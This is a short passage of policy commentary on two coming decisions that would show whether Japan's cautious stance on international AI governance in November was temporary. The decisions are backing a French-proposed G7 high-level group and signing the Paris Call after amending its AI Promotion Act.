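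Two decisions would show whether Japan's caution in November was temporary. France may ask the G7 again in December to set up its high-level group, and Japan could openly support the group instead of offering only general cooperation. Japan could also sign the Paris Call once the amendment to the AI Promotion Act is settled, since the government will no longer be able to say that signing would prejudge its own approach.
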